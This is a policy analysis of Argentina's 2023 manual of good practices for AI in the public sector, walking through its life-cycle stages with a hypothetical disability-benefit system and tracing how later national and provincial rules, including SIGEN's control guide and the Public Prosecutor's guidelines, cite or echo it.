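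The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. These include peer review from level II upwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Departments must also publish their final results.

The Canadian tool also has weaknesses. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves and must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so ignorance can make a system look safer. Even a level IV rating leads to stricter safeguards, not an automatic ban. Still, a Canadian rating has consequences that someone outside the team can check.

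### Stage 3: implementation

The team must test for security weaknesses and log what every user does, including administrators, whether the agency uses its own servers, a cloud service or both. If someone changes a setting or moves an application to another queue, the log should identify that person.

The manual asks a team planning to use a cloud service to find out, before signing the contract, what logging and auditing the provider offers. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days but applicants often complain only after several months, the team would have to negotiate a longer period or find another provider. The manual does not suggest how long to keep logs, so the team would have to notice the problem itself.

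The website must also be accessible to disabled users. The manual sets the minimum at level A, the lowest of the three levels in the international web accessibility standard. Because the website is for a disability benefit, the team should aim higher.

### Stage 4: operation and maintenance

Models can get worse after launch. If hospitals introduce a new medical certificate, for example, the benefit software may misread it. The manual recommends both automatic measurements and checks by people, who compare the model's inputs with its outputs. These human checks can reveal bias that earlier tests missed. The agency decides how often to do them and what result should trigger a correction.

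The team must document "ethical incidents" so that it can account for them and prevent repeats. Possible causes include honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by staff or the public, and security attacks. The manual does not define the term, so if a scanning fault sends 40 people to the wrong queue, one team might record an incident and another might only fix the fault. The agency should agree on a definition before launch, or its records will be a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

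The rules for internal users are stricter. The manual bans shared accounts with names such as "maintenance" because they hide who did what. Staff who join later must also make a formal ethical commitment. The person responsible for the project must authorise every change to the technology, and nobody may make a change alone or without recording it. If the agency rents a model, its contract would have to stop the supplier from updating the model without the agency's approval, though the manual does not state this.

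These rules cover only the project's own technology. If an officer pastes an applicant's medical report into a public chatbot to get a summary, the procedure doesn't apply, although data protection law does. SIGEN's later guide covers such use, according to Marval's *SIGEN Sets Controls for the Use of AI in the Public Sector*.

### After the life cycle

The software may keep running after the team breaks up, so the manual assigns continuing duties to the people the agency has formally put in charge. If the system causes harm, they must immediately and "personally" find out how far the harm extends, then repair or reverse it. The agency must set up the procedures for this in advance. In the invented project, these procedures might include moving a wrongly sorted application to the front of the queue and backdating the payments.

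But officials have to know about the harm first, and a person in the slow queue may assume that the agency is just slow. The principles include telling users when AI helps to provide a service, yet none of the project steps includes notifying applicants that software sorted their files. The agency would need to add such a notice and a simple way to question the result.

The agency must also offer the in-person service that the manual requires "without exception". According to Antik, about 40% of Argentines have limited internet access, so many applicants could need this service. The Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información left out the words "in-person" in its presentation of this requirement, so an agency that read only that version might think a telephone line was enough.

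Even the full wording guarantees only that a person will attend to the applicant. A clerk at the counter could still type the application into the same system, and the software would assign it to a queue like any other. The diagram in Annex II calls the channel a "non-technological alternative route", which suggests a process without the software, but the manual's text does not say this. To give people a real alternative, the agency has to let an officer sort their applications by hand.

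## How it was received and what later rules took from it

Several Argentine authorities have cited the manual since 2023, and some have written binding rules on the same subjects. There is no known documented case of an agency applying it to a project.

### Reactions in 2023

When the Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información presented the manual, it also described the AI course that its national technology office, ONTI, taught through the state's public administration institute. Since 2022, 184 people from 13 provinces had taken the course, 98 of them women. That is a low number, about 14 people per province. The course predates the manual, so these figures do not measure the manual's uptake.

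The Undersecretariat also announced a course on big data, and a series of talks and workshops with UNESCO for people designing AI projects in national, provincial and municipal government. The workshops could have been the best way to get the manual into use, because participants would have had real projects to try it on. But the government had only months left in office, and it is unclear whether the workshops took place.

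Press coverage was mostly friendly. El Cronista's *El Gobierno presentó un manual de buenas prácticas de inteligencia artificial* began its list of the manual's advice with not forcing the use of AI. In an interview for El Cronista's *Inteligencia artificial y ciberseguridad*, Sánchez Malcolm said that unions and the Labour Ministry had pressed the state to act because they worried about automation. She added that large technology companies, mainly American ones, also wanted the state to tell them how far they could go. She conceded that the guidance had so far applied only within the state, but thought it still mattered because the state is a major buyer of technology. She planned to bring first unions and then companies into a discussion group under the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs.

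Lawyers were more cautious. In *Argentina issues recommendations for reliable AI*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Fernández shared Marval's doubt about whether public bodies would follow the manual. Fernández is a partner at Marval and the two texts are nearly the same, so they count as one opinion. The doubt was reasonable because the recommendations were not binding.

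The IAPP version also suggests that a team comparing AI with simpler tools ask which option is less intrusive, and that the team's record of checks could resemble the records organisations keep of how they process personal data. Fernández also reported that many people expected the data protection authority and other regulators to join the Undersecretariat in writing fuller recommendations that covered privacy and intellectual property. Instead, several authorities wrote separate texts.

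### Scholars, civil society and evidence of use

Two academic surveys discuss the Disposición's place in Argentine law. One of them, *Propuestas de regulacion y recomendaciones de IA en el mundo* (Corvalan, 2024), includes two Argentine documents in its international comparison, the Disposición and the Central Bank's Communication A 7724, and notes that both rank below a law.

Antik lists the Disposición among the norms that support digital procedures and the use of AI as a tool. A separate list of the laws that apply to automated administrative acts includes only those on administrative procedure, personal data and access to information. On this reading, the Disposición helps to justify the use of AI but does little to limit it.

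Antik's survey argues that Argentina needs a clear and specific legal basis for using AI in administrative decisions, partly because everything the administration does must rest on a legal norm. This implies that advice like the manual's is not enough, though Antik does not criticise the manual directly. One of Antik's examples is the tax agency, ARCA, which uses algorithms to profile taxpayers and may open inspections without fully guaranteeing their right of defence. The manual's advice on logs and explanations would be useful there, but ARCA does not have to follow it.

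The Argentine policy institute CIPPEC, a civil-society group, published a guide to AI in the public sector in 2025. Universidad de los Andes' catalogue entry, *Guide for the Use of AI in the Public Sector in Argentina*, records that the guide covers the stages from data collection to evaluation but not the end of a system's use, which the manual also omits. CIPPEC's decision to write a guide suggests that it saw a need for more help, but it is not a criticism of the manual. No detailed critique of the manual by Argentine scholars or campaigners was found.

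There is equally little evidence about whether anyone used the manual. Antik describes systems at the social security agency, ARCA, the City of Buenos Aires and several courts without linking any of them to it. This is only weak evidence that nobody used the manual, because it does not ask teams to publish their ratings or records. The catalogue of state AI systems that Sánchez Malcolm wanted would have made it much easier to check whether teams had used the manual.

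### After the change of government

The Disposición is probably still in force under President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023. Antik listed it among existing legal bases in 2025, and two public bodies cited it in November 2025 and September 2026. None of them mentioned a repeal, amendment or replacement. This isn't conclusive, because an authority can cite a repealed act as a precedent.

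It is harder to establish who is now responsible for the manual. The government created the Ministry of Deregulation and State Transformation in July 2024. Antik describes it as the successor to the Secretariat of Public Innovation, the Undersecretariat's parent body, but this doesn't establish where the Undersecretariat's own functions went. The Chief of Cabinet also kept a role in AI policy, since Decisión Administrativa 899/2024 deals with an interministerial group on AI under that office.

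Nobody appears to have updated the manual, even to replace its superseded definition of AI. Because the manual is non-binding, this matters more than whether it is still formally valid.

### The data protection authority and the Ministry of Security

AAIP was the first national authority known to have built on the manual. In September 2024 it published the *Guía para entidades públicas y privadas en materia de Transparencia*, a guide to transparency and data protection in AI. The guide cites the manual in its second footnote, directly after the OECD Recommendation.

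The guide also divides the AI life cycle into almost the same four stages as the manual. AAIP may have taken these from the manual, but the OECD had used very similar stages since 2019, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

AAIP's guide addresses private organisations as well as public ones, which was its main addition. Its introduction warns of unfair discrimination in areas including hiring, criminal justice and financial services. Like the Recommendations, the guide is advice, but AAIP enforces the data protection law, so organisations have a stronger reason to read it than a manual from an office with no power over them.

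The Ministry of Security is a harder test of the manual's influence, because it had no institutional reason to follow an undersecretariat in another part of government. It created an AI unit in 2024 through Resolution 710/2024. It is unclear whether the ministry considered the manual when designing or running the unit. Even if it did, the manual would have constrained it only modestly, because the manual does not include UNESCO's statement against mass surveillance.

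### Buenos Aires province

The Province of Buenos Aires went much further with its *Reglas para el desarrollo, implementación y uso responsable* (2025), which Sandra Dagostino, the province's Undersecretary of Digital Government, signed on 14 November 2025. The resolution cites the Disposición as a national precedent, and its international precedents include the Asilomar, OECD and UNESCO texts that the manual had used. It also cites the European Union's AI regulation, adopted after the manual came out.

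The rules are compulsory for every provincial government body that develops, buys or uses AI. They name the Provincial Directorate of Digital Innovation as the authority that supervises, verifies and investigates systems.

Before developing or using a system, those in charge must assess its risk, document the process and place the system in one of four classes:

- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop or use these systems. Examples are systems that use subliminal techniques to make people harm themselves or others, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups for the same purpose, and social scoring.
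- High risk: these systems need compulsory mitigation and an algorithmic impact assessment. Examples include biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, the justice system and the management of employees.
- Limited risk: the example is a generic chatbot that people can recognise as one and that does not process sensitive data.
- No risk: the example is a spam filter.

The classes closely resemble those in the EU regulation and have no equivalent in the manual. They fill two of the manual's main gaps by preventing a provincial team from giving a social scoring system a good rating and launching it, and by attaching consequences to a high-risk rating.

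Some of the province's principles are closer to the manual. Under "technological reasonableness", a body must first assess whether it needs AI, and may use it only if it would substantially improve costs, efficiency and effectiveness compared with the previous method. In the manual, this is a question for the team to consider rather than a condition. The province also requires bodies to tell people, before an interaction starts, that they are dealing with an AI.

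The province reached the same conclusion about responsibility as the manual without relying on the manual's weakest premise, that software never decides anything. Its resolution accepts that AI may make decisions autonomously and still leaves final responsibility, supervision and control with human beings.

The province did not adopt the premortem, the ethical commitment record or the human alternative for people who cannot or will not use a digital service. The last omission matters most to the public. The resolution acknowledges that the digital divide puts some people at risk, but it does not guarantee them in-person service.

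The rules also give the bodies they regulate a good deal of discretion. The people in charge of a system are the first to classify its risk, and the resolution does not require an outside reviewer, require publication of the impact assessment, or set specific penalties. The hypothetical software for sorting disability applications would be hard to classify because social benefits do not appear among the high-risk examples. The list is open-ended, so a cautious team would still choose "high", but a team in a hurry could argue that sorting files has only a minimal effect on anyone's rights and choose "limited".

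Article 15 creates a register of AI systems and requires each body to enter those it uses or develops, in a form that the Undersecretariat of Digital Government will set. The register resembles the national catalogue that Sánchez Malcolm had wanted, although the article does not provide for public access. La Nación's *La provincia de Buenos Aires aprobó un marco para regular el uso* (2026) reports that the province approved a further framework in July 2026, which treats AI as a tool for improving public management and widening access to rights. It is unclear whether that framework draws on the manual.

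The 2025 resolution covers the provincial administration, so it probably does not apply to municipalities. El Cronista noted that the province's compulsory rules appeared a few days after the municipality of Zárate gave an AI the rank of director. That appointment is hard to reconcile with either the province's or the manual's version of human responsibility.

Antik reports that another province, Santa Fe, has a new constitution of September 2025 that requires human intervention to be possible in automated decisions that significantly affect fundamental rights. This resembles the manual's principle of human oversight, but the idea is common in international texts, and nothing indicates that Santa Fe took it from the manual.

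### SIGEN's guide to AI controls

The manual's closest national successor is a guide to AI controls from the auditing body SIGEN. Bertolotti reported its approval on 22 June 2026 in *Nación aprobó una guía de control para regular la Inteligencia Artificial*. The guide is 16 pages long, according to Canal-AR's *La SIGEN publicó una guía para controlar el uso de inteligencia artificial*, and applies across the national public sector.

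SIGEN divided the use of AI into two kinds. In the first, individual employees use generative tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini that are not integrated into their institution's systems. Each institution should have a usage policy approved by its IT department, and its lawyers should examine the tools' terms and conditions. The institution should also prevent staff from using unauthorised applications and from entering confidential or personal information. If AI helps with an important decision, a person must review the output.

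The second kind consists of AI systems built into an organisation's processes, applications or decisions. Here SIGEN set fourteen control objectives, running from planning and feasibility to live operation, incidents and attacks. As Marval and Canal-AR describe the guide, it compares with the manual as follows:

| Subject | Manual (2023) | SIGEN guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using public chatbots | No specific procedure | Usage policy, legal review, training and limits on what staff may enter |
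| Need for AI | Team considers simpler solutions | Body assesses feasibility and justifies its choice of AI |
| Ethical commitment record | Team members sign it | Each member of the development team signs it |
| Logs | Team logs what every user does | Body can reconstruct operations, identify those responsible and trace changes to settings |
| Suppliers | Team asks cloud providers about logging and auditing | Contracts include the body's security, audit and control requirements |
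| Attacks | Team tests for security weaknesses | Body also guards against malicious data meant to mislead the model |
| Incidents | Team documents ethical incidents | Body records technical and ethical incidents |

SIGEN's guide strongly resembles the manual, but this does not show that SIGEN worked from it. Canal-AR names the OECD and UNESCO principles as the guide's references, and Marval's account does not mention the Disposición. The similar advice on bias, explanations and human review in both texts could have come from those shared sources.

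The ethical commitment record is harder to trace to UNESCO or the OECD, because neither UNESCO's ten principles nor the OECD's five include one. SIGEN's guide uses the same Spanish name, *acta de compromiso ético*, for a document with the same function, so direct borrowing from the Recommendations is plausible. SIGEN could also have taken the idea from an intermediate text, since the guide updates an earlier SIGEN audit programme for AI systems.

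The more important difference is that auditors may check projects against the guide, which Marval describes as a reference for future audits. Marval says it complements SIGEN's general standards on internal control and information technology, which date from 2014 and 2022. In the disability benefit project, an auditor could ask to see the feasibility assessment, the origin of the training files, the signed records and the logs. The guide's rules on individual use would apply to the officer who pasted a medical report into a public chatbot, a case the manual's procedure did not cover.

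SIGEN also stated the point about responsibility more usefully, saying that it stays with the officials and the "organisational structures" that introduce a system. An agency therefore remains responsible even when no single person chose the step that caused the harm.

It is unclear how much of the guide is compulsory. Canal-AR writes that SIGEN demands a usage policy for individual tools, and it presents documenting AI-generated content as a duty. Marval writes that SIGEN only recommends such a policy, and it presents disclosing AI-generated content as good practice. An agency would be wise to assume that an auditor may look for any of these controls, whatever their legal force.

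The division into two kinds of use may also be hard to apply. Canal-AR gives Copilot as an example of an individual tool, but an assistant that can search a ministry's files and send messages is both an individual tool and part of the ministry's systems. So is an AI agent that an employee sets up to process a queue of requests. If the employee's manager classifies the agent as individual use, the fourteen control objectives would not apply to it. A sensible rule would classify tools by what they can access and change, regardless of how many people use them.

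SIGEN's own capacity is probably the greatest constraint. Antik found that the state's auditors were short of technical skills and that existing controls concentrated on the formalities of contracts. Auditors can learn from a guide what to ask for, but they still have to judge the answers. When verifying that data are representative, for example, an auditor with statistical training could compare the benefit software's error rates for psychiatric and other applicants, while one without it might only confirm that the agency has a document entitled "representativeness".

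### The Public Prosecutor's Office

The most recent known citation comes from outside the national executive. On 4 September 2026, the national Public Prosecutor's Office (Ministerio Público Fiscal) issued *Resolución PGN 64/26*, which approves guidelines on AI and makes them compulsory for all members of the Office. The resolution lists the manual and AAIP's guide among its national sources. It does not list SIGEN's guide, which was then less than three months old, although the list ends with "among others".

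Like the manual's pre-cycle, the guidelines start with the institutional need a system would meet. Their life cycle extends further than the manual's, to retiring a system, revoking access to it and disposing of its data. They expressly cover AI agents and use the OECD's newer definition of AI. Until the office regulates individual use, the resolution itself bans staff from entering confidential case information or personal data in publicly accessible AI tools.

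An anonymous staff survey in August and September 2025 helped shape these rules. About 40% of the staff took part, and they reported wide use of free and paid chatbots, both at work and in private. Of those who responded, 93.3% supported the regulated adoption of AI, and 76.3% wanted clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so support across the whole office could be lower. The chatbot use is still significant because these employees had started using AI without a project team, a prototype or any of the stages the Undersecretariat had organised its advice around.
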